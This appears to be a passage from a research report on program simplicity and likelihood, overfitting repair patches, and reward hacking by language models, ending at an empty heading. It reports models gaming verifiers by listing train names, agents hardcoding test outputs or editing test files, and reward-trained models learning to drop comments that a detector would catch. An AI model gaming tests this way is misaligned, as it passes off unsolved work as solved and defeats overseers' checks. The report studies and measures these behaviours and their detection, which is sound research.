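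Each task is a yes-or-no question about a string, such as whether a 100-digit number is prime or whether ten unknown positions contain an odd number of 1s. LLM-PV reached 100% test accuracy on 10 of 13 tasks when GPT-5-Thinking could run code while it worked, and on one when it could not. Small neural networks trained on the same 200 examples stayed near 50%, the accuracy of guessing, on most tasks.

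In a logged run on prime numbers, GPT-5-Thinking began with rules about the last digit and the sum of the digits. It moved on to rules about remainders, which fitted the training examples well, and ended with the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for primality.

Accuracy also depends on how familiar the program is to the model. Adding 47 to each number before testing whether it is prime adds only a few tokens to the program, but accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6% for GPT-5-Thinking and to 68.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On another task, the label depended on the SHA-256 hash of the input. A program for this can be short, because Python's standard library computes the hash, yet no method did much better than guessing. The examples look random, so a model can't recognize the hash function from them.

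Singhal and colleagues prove a guarantee that separates the two roles. Let *q* be the probability that a proposed program has an error of at most *ε*. If the model makes at least ln(*δ*/2)/ln(1−*q*) proposals, then with probability at least 1−*δ* the chosen program satisfies

error ≤ *ε* + 2√(ln(4*k*/*δ*) / (2*m*)),

where *k* is the number of proposals and *m* the number of held-out examples. With five proposals, 100 held-out examples and 95% confidence, the square-root term alone adds 35 percentage points, and *q* has to be at least 52%. The perfect scores are therefore much better than the theorem promises.

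### Patches that pass the tests

Automated program repair offers a more direct test of likelihood. A repair tool changes a faulty program until it passes its test suite, so the result can overfit the tests. *ComPass* (2026) follows the usual terms and calls a patch plausible if it passes all the tests, correct if it also does what the developer intended, and overfitting if it is plausible but not correct. Qi and colleagues found in 2015 that most plausible patches from the tools of the time were overfitting.

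Repair researchers often call the negative log probability of a patch its "entropy", whether summed or averaged over its tokens. *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports entropy for patches by nine language models, which generated 200 patches per bug. The table gives per-token averages for some of the models on Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs.

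| Model and task | Correct | Plausible | Fails tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, write one line | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| InCoder 6.7B, fill a gap | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Codex, fill a gap | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| GPT-NeoX, write the whole function | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The study reports 32 such comparisons across two sets of bugs, and patches that failed the tests had the highest average in all of them. Correct patches had a lower average than plausible ones in 26 comparisons, the same average in 3 and a higher one in 3. Likelihood therefore separated failing patches from the rest more reliably than it separated correct patches from plausible ones, and a test suite can already detect failing patches.

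*Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (Yang, Kolak et al., 2024) compares each patch with the code it replaces. Its measure, entropy-delta, is the entropy of the original code minus the entropy of the patch, given the code before and after it. If the original line has an entropy of 1.0 and the new line 0.5, the entropy-delta is +0.5, meaning the new line is more predictable.

One bug in Defects4J crashes a charting program when a variable is empty. The developer's fix, which checks for this first, has an entropy-delta of +0.25. A repair tool's patch also prevents the crash and passes every test, but it does not do what the developer intended, and its entropy-delta is −1.18. A third patch, which fails the tests, scores −0.39, so entropy-delta ranks the overfitting patch last.

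Yang and colleagues then ranked 1,290 plausible patches for 197 bugs, each of which had exactly one correct patch. Entropy-delta, computed with InCoder, ranked the correct patch first for 127 bugs (64%). Shibboleth, a tool that compares the code and the tests it runs before and after a patch, did so for 85. Random choice would pick the correct patch for at least 33 bugs on average. This is good evidence that likelihood can distinguish correct patches from overfitting ones.

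The gap seems wider here than in the 2022 study, perhaps because the patches came from different sources. In that study, each model scored its own patches, so even the wrong ones were fairly probable under the model. Yang and colleagues scored patches from seven other repair methods. Code that a tool assembles from templates may look unnatural, which would make it easier to detect.

In another test, they labelled a patch correct if its entropy-delta was positive. The first four rows of the table give their results on 2,147 plausible patches, next to those of Panther, a trained classifier. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

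| | Entropy-delta | Panther |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of accepted patches that are correct) | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Recall (share of correct patches accepted) | 76.0% | 75.7% |
| Share of overfitting patches rejected | 62.4% | 69.6% |
| Accuracy | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Implied share of correct patches in the data | 82% | 56% |
| Precision if 15% of patches were correct | 27% | 31% |

The precision of 90% looks impressive, but precision depends on how many of the patches are correct to begin with. If that share is *π*, then

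accuracy = *π* × recall + (1 − *π*) × share of overfitting patches rejected.

Solving for *π* gives 82% for entropy-delta and 56% for Panther, so the two columns seem to describe different mixtures of patches. Neither mixture fits Yang and colleagues' description of the data, in which each bug has one correct patch and several incorrect ones. In their ranking data, 15% of the patches are correct. At that share, with the same error rates, about three quarters of the patches entropy-delta accepts would be wrong, and Panther would be slightly more precise.

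*Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) criticises the whole field on related grounds. Many evaluations combine patches from different experiments or add human-written ones, producing a mixture that no developer would encounter. Williams and colleagues instead ran repair tools under the same conditions and time limit, then tested six leading detectors on the resulting patches. Two of the detectors analyse the code, two run it on further inputs, and two use machine learning.

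They compared the detectors with a developer who inspects patches in random order. If *K* of *N* patches are correct, the probability of finding at least one in *n* tries is

1 − C(*N*−*K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

Random selection did better than each detector in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the detector. It is hard to beat partly because there are often few patches to choose from. In an earlier experiment by Petke and colleagues, the median number of different plausible patches per tool and bug was two. If one of the two is correct, a developer who checks them in random order finds it on the first try half the time and otherwise on the second. A detector that rejects the correct patch does more harm than good. Using likelihood only to rank the patches avoids this problem, because a correct patch with a low score stays on the list.

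### Averages, prompts and memorized code

Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives an average, which is no longer a description length. Suppose a short patch has four tokens of 3 bits each, for a total of 12 bits and an average of 3. If a longer patch adds 20 routine tokens of 0.2 bits each, its total rises to 16 bits but its average falls to 0.67, so ranking by the average puts the longer patch first. A lookup table can benefit in the same way, because its brackets and commas become highly predictable after a few entries. In the 2022 study, ranking by the total found correct patches slightly sooner than ranking by the average because, according to the researchers, the total favours short patches.

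Yang and colleagues describe a similar risk, that a subtly wrong solution in several readable lines can be more probable per token under the model than a correct but difficult solution in one line. They call it "specious" to equate predictability with correctness, because a model learns to imitate code that includes bugs and often lacks information about what the developer wanted.

The prompt can also remove most of the penalty for memorizing. A table of nine examples, each with a two-digit input and a two-digit output, contains 36 digits. Without access to the examples, the model needs about 3.3 bits to encode each digit, or 120 bits in all. If the prompt lists the examples, the model can copy them, and with a probability of 0.98 per digit, the whole table takes about 1 bit.

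Exact Bayesian updating would not have this problem. Showing the examples would raise the probability of the correct table and of the general rule by the same factor, so the table's description would still be 120 bits longer because of its digits. Those bits would just be counted where the program starts a table of the examples, instead of at the digits. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that a language model lowers the probability of starting a table by exactly the right amount. It is safer to compute the description length with a prompt that leaves out the example outputs, and to use the examples only to check whether the program fits. The prompt can still include a written description of the task if it doesn't contain the answers.

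Code that the model has memorized is harder to deal with. If the model saw the developer's fix for a bug during training, it will give that fix a high likelihood whether or not likelihood indicates correct code in general, which inflates the results of repair studies. The bugs in Defects4J come from public projects, and when Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to fix the charting bug, it gave the correct fix and also identified the developer's original change. The 2022 study checked 128 fixes by models with public training data and found that 20 (about 16%) matched the developer's fix and appeared in that data.

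Searching the training data for identical text misses functions that a model has memorized but writes differently. To find these, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, compare a model trained on a function with an earlier version that was not. They give both models the function's first line and the code before it, then run the functions the models write on about ten inputs. They count the function as memorized if the later model's version matches the original's output on at least 80% of the inputs, the earlier model's version does not, and the later model's text differs from the original.

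Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the functions met this definition, depending on the model and the data. Meeus and colleagues had selected functions with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, so the figures don't apply to code in general. In one case, the later model rewrote a function with little of the original wording but kept its hard-coded logic, while the earlier model generated something different. Such arbitrary constants would normally make a program unlikely under a model. If the model has memorized them, they may barely lower the program's likelihood, so a program that stores answers can score as well as a familiar general one. Comparing the program's likelihood under both versions of the model could reveal this, but developers rarely publish a version from just before a model saw the relevant code.

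Reinforcement learning creates a similar problem because it deliberately makes rewarded outputs more probable. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass tests. If programs with a branch for each test pass, training can raise the probability of such code from one in a million to one in four. Its description length under the model then falls from about 20 bits to 2, although the code is no more general than before. This is another case of choosing the description language after seeing the data.

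The natural precaution is to compute the code's likelihood under a separate base model trained only to predict text. Its probabilities cannot reflect what passed the tests, unless the tests or their answers were in its training data. But it may give low probabilities to correct code in a style the reward-trained model has developed, so a low likelihood alone would not show that a program is fitted to the tests.

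## Do models trained on test rewards write lookup tables?

Many developers train code models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a task, an automatic check scores each one, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. For code, the check is usually a test suite, so a program that passes every test by memorizing the expected outputs earns the same reward as one that solves the general problem.

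*Magistral* (2025), a report by the company Mistral on reasoning models, describes a simple version of the calculation. Training promotes or suppresses each answer according to its reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose a model writes eight programs for a task. Three are general, one is a lookup table, and four fail the tests. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, the average is 0.5, and all four passing programs receive +0.5. On a harder task, the lookup table might be the only program that passes. The average is then 0.125, so the table receives +0.875 and the other seven programs receive −0.125.

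A model can write a lookup table only for answers it has, so the clearest evidence comes from tasks that give it the same examples used to check its program.

### Listing trains instead of stating a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models tasks from inductive logic programming. Each task describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train as eastbound or westbound. The model has to state a minimal rule that covers all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

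Every train and car also has a name. On one task, GPT-5-mini stated that train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound, and so on up to train9. On another, GPT-5 wrote something that looks more like a rule, in which a train is eastbound if it has one of several cars listed by name. Both models memorized the examples, and their answers pass a check that only compares the labels.

Helff and colleagues detect such answers by renaming the trains and cars, keeping attributes such as color, and testing the model's original answer on the renamed task. A rule such as "has a red car" still gives the right labels, but an answer that uses the name "train0" fails because that name no longer refers to anything. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes with the old names and fails with the new ones.

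This check cannot detect a spurious rule. Renaming the trains doesn't change their attributes, so any rule about attributes that fits the original trains also fits the renamed ones. An answer with a separate clause for each train, describing it by its attributes instead of its name, would also pass. The shortcut counts are therefore a minimum for the number of memorized answers, and some tasks counted as solved may have spurious rules.

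Each model answered 1,000 tasks across 20 difficulty levels. The table totals the paper's counts separately for the ten easier and ten harder levels.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Solved, levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
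| GPT-5-nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 (7B and 32B) | 0 | 0 | 0–2% |
| Ministral 3 (three sizes) | 0 | 0 | 2–7% |
| GPT-4 models and GPT-5 chat | 0 | 0 | 0–14% |

The paper's text gives slightly different totals, with 84 shortcuts for GPT-5-mini at high effort and, across all models, 40 in the easier levels and 458 in the harder ones. GPT-5-nano accounts for 368. Without it, the table still shows 4 shortcuts in the easier levels and 128 in the harder ones, so the increase with difficulty doesn't depend on one model.

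### Is RLVR the cause?

Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, because the models they class as trained without it produced none. But RLVR does not always lead to shortcuts. Both Olmo 3 models were trained with it and produced none. GPT-5-mini at low effort also produced none, though the paper marks its classification of OpenAI's models as presumed. Olmo 3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer than Olmo 3, produced 13 shortcuts in 1,000 answers. This fits the idea that more RLVR leads to more listing, but it is weak evidence.

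Helff and colleagues' classification of the Ministral 3 models as reasoning models without RLVR is doubtful. In their table, they list the models' reinforcement learning as using a judge. According to the developer's report, *Ministral 3* (2026), each size comes in an instruct version and a reasoning version. The instruct version learned from example answers and a model of human preferences. The reasoning version first had reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual tasks, which looks like RLVR, and then a second stage in which a language model judged the answers.

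Helff and colleagues list the Ministral models only by size, so it is unclear whether they tested the reasoning or the instruct versions. The reasoning versions were probably trained with RLVR, which would make them further examples of RLVR-trained models that showed no shortcuts. The instruct versions are not reasoning models. Either way, the results don't show how a reasoning model behaves without RLVR. Only 47% to 61% of the Ministral models' answers were valid logic programs, which also left fewer chances to observe a shortcut.

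A training experiment gives better evidence of cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the check with the original names and the other using the check with new names, and kept everything else the same.

When the model was trained with the original-name check, its scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Its score with the original names then kept rising, while its score with the new names levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. In the copy trained on renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero.

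The experiment shows that a model can learn to write lists when trained with a check that accepts them. GPT-5-nano may not have learned to write them this way, because OpenAI may have trained it on quite different tasks. The results all come from one benchmark about trains, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for other kinds of reasoning.

### Why harder tasks produce more lists

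The harder tasks may have longer rules, and a longer rule makes a lookup table more competitive on length, as in the crossover between lookup tables and general rules. Or the rules may be harder to find, so that a model falls back on a lookup table when its search fails. Rule length and search difficulty probably increase together across the levels, and the data do not separate their effects.

Rule length alone doesn't explain the shortcuts. GPT-5-mini faced the same tasks, with equally long rules, at all three effort settings, but its shortcuts rose from 0 to 32 to 84. Models also don't always write a list when they fail to find the rule. The table below compares failures (calculated from rounded percentages) and shortcuts on the 250 hardest tasks.

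| Model | Tasks not solved | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | about 125 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | about 140 | 59 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | about 192 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | about 230 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | about 242 | 184 |

Helff and colleagues suggest that models use some of the extra computation to find shortcuts. Another possible explanation is that at low effort GPT-5-mini submits the first plausible rule without checking it, so it doesn't look for an alternative.

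Adding more trains to a task while keeping its rule the same could separate the explanations, because only the list would get longer. Models that list because a list is shorter should then do it less often, while models that list because they can't find the rule should continue. Extra trains might also make the rule easier to find, so the experiment would have to control for that.

### Hardcoded answers in programming tasks

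A hardcoded solution, which returns the expected test outputs instead of computing them, is the programming equivalent of listing trains. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how often coding agents write hardcoded solutions. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and put each in a folder with a test script and test cases. The agent could read and edit every file in the folder, but it wasn't told that the researchers had held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem.

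They count a solution as hardcoded if it handles some or all test cases in a way that doesn't solve the problem in general. The code may contain the answers or read them from the test file. A separate category, heuristic solutions, covers code that does some computation but isn't correct for all inputs. One kind solves small inputs by brute force and returns 0 for all large ones.

To find suspicious solutions, the researchers used the held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and language models that read the code. A person then reviewed the flagged cases. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some valid answers or contained an error. The table shows the number of problems with each kind of solution, calculated from the reported percentages.

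| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heuristic, 145 clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hardcoded, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Heuristic, 9 ambiguous problems | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Agents rarely hardcoded answers when the tests were sound. Some ambiguous problems had arbitrary expected outputs, so even an agent that wrote a correct program would almost certainly fail unless it copied the answers or changed the tests.

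Held-out tests detected reward hacking, which means earning the score in a way the designers did not intend, only imperfectly. Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, but only seven of these were reward hacking. Three were heuristic solutions, and four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed a special case. Three of Sonnet 4's heuristic solutions also passed every visible and hidden test. GPT-5, reading the code, wrongly flagged one solution on the clear problems and missed no known case. The researchers only spot-checked solutions that nothing had flagged, so all the methods may have missed some cases.

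Gabor and colleagues also ran ten models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in the same setup. They found no significant overall trend in reward hacking over time. It fell among Anthropic's reasoning models, although the researchers can't rule out that these models now reward hack on harder problems than the ones tested. They also quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report published with the model in September 2025. On Anthropic's private set of tasks prone to reward hacking, Sonnet 4 failed hidden tests 5% of the time and triggered a classifier 14% of the time. For Sonnet 4.5, both figures were 1%. It is unclear whether the classifier counts heuristic solutions. If it does, that may explain much of the difference between 5% and 14%.

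Gomez (2026) reports more recent figures in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* Gomez ran eight models five times on each of nine ambiguous EvilGenie problems, and counted a run as hardcoded if GPT-4o found stored answers in the final code and the agent had not edited the tests.

| Model | Hardcoded, of 45 runs | Edited the tests | Hardcoded, with policy and reporting tool |
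|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 22 | 0 |
| All eight | 50 of 360 | 35 of 360 | 4 of 360 |

The eight models hardcoded answers in 14% of runs, mostly after reading the test file. This figure overstates the rate for recent models in general, because Gomez screened 14 models and kept only those that hacked the reward in at least 8% of runs. Two of the excluded models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-plus, never hacked it. The problems were also chosen for their faulty tests, and on nine sound problems the rates were close to zero.

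In the last column, the agents had a written policy against reward hacking and a tool for reporting faulty tests to a person. Total reward hacking, including edited tests, fell from 23.6% to 5.3% of runs, and the share of problems solved did not detectably change. The instructions also told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the wording may explain part of the effect.

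In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately changed a test so that it contradicted the written description, and told the agent to follow the description. Any solution that passes must therefore break the instructions. For example, if the task is to recognize prime numbers and a test expects "false" for 7, a program can pass by adding a branch that returns "false" for 7. Like the leap-year program that stores 1900, this program is a general rule with one memorized exception, but here the exception is wrong.

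When one expected output per task was changed, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench. These rates include passes that agents got by editing the tests or redefining what "equal" means, so they don't measure hardcoding alone. On the SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's models mostly added special cases for the tests, while Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the test files.

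Small changes to the setup greatly changed how often models cheated. On LiveCodeBench tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose prompt and in 1% when the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. With the stricter prompt, o3 still cheated in 33% of cases. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on SWE-bench tasks to almost zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues' results therefore reflect what a model does under particular instructions more than a fixed tendency to memorize.

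### Training on weak tests

None of these coding studies trained a model, so they can't show that test rewards caused the hardcoding. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a training experiment with the main hypotheses and analyses registered in advance. It used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. One group of models was rewarded for passing these tests, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Both groups started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained on 250 tasks for 400 steps, with five runs each.

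About 15% of the programs that passed the weak tests failed the larger set. An audit of all 2,821 of these programs found that 48% were wrong, while the rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests. In 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the weak tests, every program that passed them failed the larger set. Training on those groups promoted only those programs, as in the calculation for the hard task.

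Even so, Zhang found no sign that the models learned to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set stayed about the same throughout training, including when it was extended to 800 steps. A targeted search of the code found no signs of reward hacking. On the task that most often rewarded wrong code, all 55 wrong programs were different. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, so the weak tests mostly let existing errors through. These programs were closer to what this report calls spurious rules than to lookup tables.

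Training on the weaker tests hurt performance on new tasks only slightly, if at all. Models trained on the stronger tests did 0.2 percentage points better, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Results were similar for two other models, with 1.3 billion and 1 billion parameters.

The results may differ from those of the train experiment because listing the eastbound trains earns a reward on every train task, so each success reinforces the same habit. In the Python tasks, a bug that passes three tests on one task usually earns no reward on the next. But the Olmo model was also several times larger and trained to reason at length, and Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training.

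## Can simplicity signals flag hardcoded solutions?

A hardcoded solution usually contains the answers it returns, so software may be able to detect it from the code, without running it on new inputs. Most of the signs are based on properties used earlier to choose between programs, such as their length, constants and likelihood.

### How to compute the signals

One signal is the program's size divided by the number of visible tests. A lookup table needs an entry for every test, so its ratio never falls below the size of one entry, while a general function's ratio falls towards zero as the number of tests rises. The auditor can also ask the model to solve the task again with more tests and check whether the new program is longer.

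Another signal is the share of test inputs and outputs that recur in the code as literals, which are values written out in full, such as 217 or "Boston". Almost every program contains 0, 1 or True, so these should count for little. One way to do this is to give each value *v* the weight

−log₂(share of ordinary programs that contain *v*).

A value found in half of all programs then has a weight of 1, and a value found in one program in 1,000 has a weight of about 10. The signal is the total weight of the recurring values divided by the total weight of all the test values.

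An auditor can also count the tests whose whole input the program compares with a constant. Dictionary keys count too if the program looks up the whole input, because a lookup amounts to an equality check. Comparisons with only part of the input, or with a value computed from it, do not count.

The last signal uses a separate base model. It measures how much more likely the code becomes when the model can see the tests:

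log₂ P(code | description, tests) − log₂ P(code | description).

Conditioning on the tests removes most of the penalty for memorizing them, and the size of that drop signals hardcoding. A program that doesn't hardcode answers but has an unusual style is unlikely with or without the tests, so the effect of its style largely cancels out in the comparison.

### An invented task with five tests

Suppose a model has to write a function that adds up all the divisors of a number. This task is invented for illustration. The five visible tests are 12 → 28, 20 → 42, 36 → 91, 97 → 98 and 100 → 217, and all three of these solutions pass them:

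```python
# A general function
def f(n):
    return sum(d for d in range(1, n + 1) if n % d == 0)

# A dictionary of answers
def f(n):
    return {12: 28, 20: 42, 36: 91, 97: 98, 100: 217}[n]

# A general function with two special cases
def f(n):
    if n == 36: return 91
    if n == 100: return 217
    return sum(d + n // d for d in range(1, int(n ** 0.5) + 1) if n % d == 0)
```

The last solution saves time by adding divisors in pairs, such as 3 and 4 for 12. But it counts the square root of a square number twice, so without the special cases it would return 97 for 36. The special cases hide this error for the two squares in the tests, but for 49 the function returns 64 instead of 57.

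The table gives the signals for these invented solutions. Size is the number of tokens after the function's first line. The literal share is calculated as if all ten test values were equally rare. The likelihood figures are based on the same assumptions as before, that seeing the tests saves about 3.3 bits per copied digit and doesn't affect the likelihood of the rest of the code.

| Signal | General function | Dictionary | Two special cases |
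|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 22 tokens | 25 tokens | 45 tokens |
| Size per visible test | 4.4 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Growth per added test | 0 | 4 | 7 for a square, otherwise 0 |
| Test values that recur as literals | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Tests whose whole input the code checks for | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Rise in likelihood | about 0 bits | about 72 bits | about 33 bits |

Size is the least useful signal here. The dictionary is only three tokens longer than the general function, and an auditor who sees only the dictionary doesn't know how long a general solution would be. The partly general program is the longest of the three.

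The literal share and the input checks rank the solutions correctly, but both depend on details. If the tests included 1 → 1, the general function would contain that value, because its range starts at 1. Without weights, its literal share would rise from 0% to 17%. Counting input checks by searching for `==` would find one in the general function and none in the dictionary.

The rise in likelihood also depends on the base model. A model that can add up divisors would give 28 a high probability after 12, even without the tests. Only the inputs would then be hard to predict, so the dictionary would raise the likelihood by less, about 36 bits.

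Growth clearly separates the dictionary from the general function, but measuring it requires another run of the model and more tests. An auditor who has more tests can instead run the original program on them, and the dictionary will fail.

### Measurements on real programs

In *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested literals and input checks on a large scale. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model, write solutions to programming-contest problems in up to three rounds. In one setting, the model could not change the tests, and they told it in the prompt that a program would count as a success if it recognized the example inputs and printed the expected outputs. GPT-5.4 labelled the solutions as honest or as shortcuts. A person checked 305 of the labels with help from a language model and agreed with 97% of them.

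Their literal detector combines seven features of the code: the share of visible inputs that appear as literals, the share of visible outputs that do, the number of printed literals, the number of comparisons with literals, the number of branches, whether the program reads its input, and the program's length. When a shortcut and an honest solution to the same problem both passed the visible tests, the detector scored the shortcut higher 98.3% of the time on average. Scoring by the length of the model's final reply did so only 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Length was therefore a weak signal by itself, although a reply is not quite the same as a program.

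These programs were easy cases because the prompt had allowed hardcoding and 93% of the shortcuts mentioned it in a comment. A harder test used copies of the model that the researchers had trained with rewards for passing tests and penalties from a detector based on the words in the code. These copies had learned to leave out comments that revealed the hardcoding. The literal detector still flagged 89% of 344 shortcuts, but it also flagged 17% of 1,233 honest solutions, so about 59% of the programs it flagged were shortcuts.

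This directly measures literal features, but on only one reward-trained model, which has eight billion parameters. Jiang and colleagues did not test growth or the rise in likelihood.

There is older evidence about size from program repair. Some tools rank patches by how similar the new code is to the old, on the assumption that a correct patch changes little. *Attention* (2022) tested three sets of such similarity features on 271 correct and 271 overfitting patches. For overfitting patches, the set that measures changes to the syntax tree had a precision and recall of 44%, and the other two reached 46% to 49%, all below the 50% that random labels would give.

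On all 2,760 patches in the study, the syntax-tree features had a precision of 90%, but 90% of the patches were overfitting, and the method recognized only 12% of the correct ones. When it ranked the patches for each bug, the first correct one came seventh out of about 13 on average, roughly where random order would put a single correct patch.

*Automated Classification of Overfitting Patches with Statically Extracted Code Features* (2019) describes ODS, a trained classifier that combines many features of the code. In one test, ODS was trained on more than 9,000 patches and then classified 15 from a software project it had not seen. It found 10 of the 11 overfitting patches and accepted all four correct ones. This is a good result, but the sample is very small, and Williams and colleagues' later results for leading detectors were much less encouraging.

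The table compares these results. Precision in the last two rows is calculated from the reported rates. The 22-feature version adds 15 features that describe changes to the test file.

| Detector | Programs tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of syntax trees | 542 patches, half correct | 44% | 44% |
| ODS classifier | 15 patches | 100% | 91% |
| Seven literal features | 1,577 programs from reward-trained models | 59% | 89% |
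| Literal and test-edit features (22) | The same 1,577 programs | 71% | 78% |

### False alarms and missed tables

With few tests, a preference for short programs can favor the dictionary. In the invented task, a dictionary for *m* tests takes 4*m* + 5 tokens, so with four tests it takes 21, one fewer than the general function. If the general solution took 200 tokens, the dictionary would be shorter for up to 48 tests. Program size is therefore least reliable as a signal on hard tasks, which tend to need longer general solutions. Helff and colleagues found most of the shortcuts on such tasks.

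Literals cause false alarms when a correct program needs them. A program that converts country names to codes has to contain the codes, and a contest solution that answers "YES" or "NO" usually contains both words. Giving common values little weight helps with the second case but not the first. The auditor could also ignore constants that appear in the task description, but should first remove any sample tests from it. Otherwise the check would miss hardcoded answers to those tests.

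Gabor and colleagues describe a harder case, in which one problem's tests required different numbers of decimal places for different answers, with no rule behind the choice. Claude's program computed the answer and then compared it with eight known outputs to select the format. GPT-5 flagged this as reward hacking, but the researchers did not, because the program had solved the problem and used the known outputs only for formatting. A detector that looks for literals in the code would probably have flagged it too. GPT-5 also flagged a legitimate program because it contained an adjustable parameter. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the human check showed that GPT-5.4 had wrongly labelled two programs as shortcuts, because each returned a constant that was correct for every input.

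Mixed solutions have the opposite problem. If the invented task had 50 tests and a program stored the answers to two of them, only 4% of the test values would recur as literals. The auditor should therefore look at the number of rare matches as well as their share, and measure the total rise in likelihood rather than the average per token. One of Jiang and colleagues' best detectors applies this idea to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing each token. It scores every token and averages only the eight highest scores.

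Gabor and colleagues report that agents often combine a general algorithm with stored answers, which lets them pass many held-out tests. In all three cases where Claude hardcoded answers on a clear problem, it stored only a few, and some of these programs failed even the visible tests. In the setting with fixed tests, Jiang and colleagues found that 7.4% of the programs that failed the visible tests were unsuccessful attempts at hardcoding. An auditor who checks only passing programs would miss these failed attempts.

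A model can also write an enumeration that looks like a rule, as GPT-5 did with its list of named cars. In the invented task, a polynomial of degree four can pass through all five tests. Written in powers of *n*, it has no equality checks, and its coefficients would generally match none of the test values. The likelihood signal might miss it too, because a base model could not easily predict the coefficients even with the tests in view. But the polynomial needs another coefficient for each new test, so its growth would expose it. Running it on another number would also expose it.

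### Wrong programs with nothing stored

Some wrong programs are shorter than any correct solution and store no answers. Gabor and colleagues recount an early example from GenProg, a program repair tool that evolves code by trial and error. Asked to sort a list, GenProg produced a program that returned an empty list, which passed because the check tested only whether the output was in order. The program contains no test values, does not compare anything with the input, and does not grow with the number of tests.

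In early program repair, many overfitting patches deleted functionality. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts that Qi and colleagues found many such patches in 2015 among those generated by GenProg and two similar tools. If a feature fails a test and no other test needs it, removing the feature can be enough to pass. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) lists the loss of core functionality and new security vulnerabilities among the harms of patches that such tools had accepted.

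A preference for short programs makes this problem worse, since deleting code always makes a program shorter. Likelihood may not help either, because Yang and colleagues score a deleted line by comparing it with a blank line. A blank line is often easy to predict, so deleting an unusual but necessary line can look like an improvement.

Repair researchers have dealt with deletions by adding specific rules. *Attention* describes one such method, Anti-patterns, which rejects certain kinds of edit regardless of test results, including deleting a control statement, deleting a loop counter and adding an early exit. This catches some harmful deletions, but it also rejects correct patches that need to remove such code.

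Language models that read code can miss these programs too. When models in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) correctly identified a reward hack, they typically quoted the hardcoded pattern or other specific code. But they tended to dismiss degenerate implementations as poor engineering, even after the researchers made the instructions more explicit.

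A detector that looks for literals finds little when a model exploits the test harness, because the cheating happens outside the solution. When Qwen3-8B could edit the tests, 98% of its shortcuts did so. The seven literal features ranked a shortcut above an honest solution only 61% of the time. The shortcut came with the shorter reply in about 78% of comparisons. An auditor can detect this kind of cheating more directly by comparing the test files before and after the run.

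### Flagging programs for an audit

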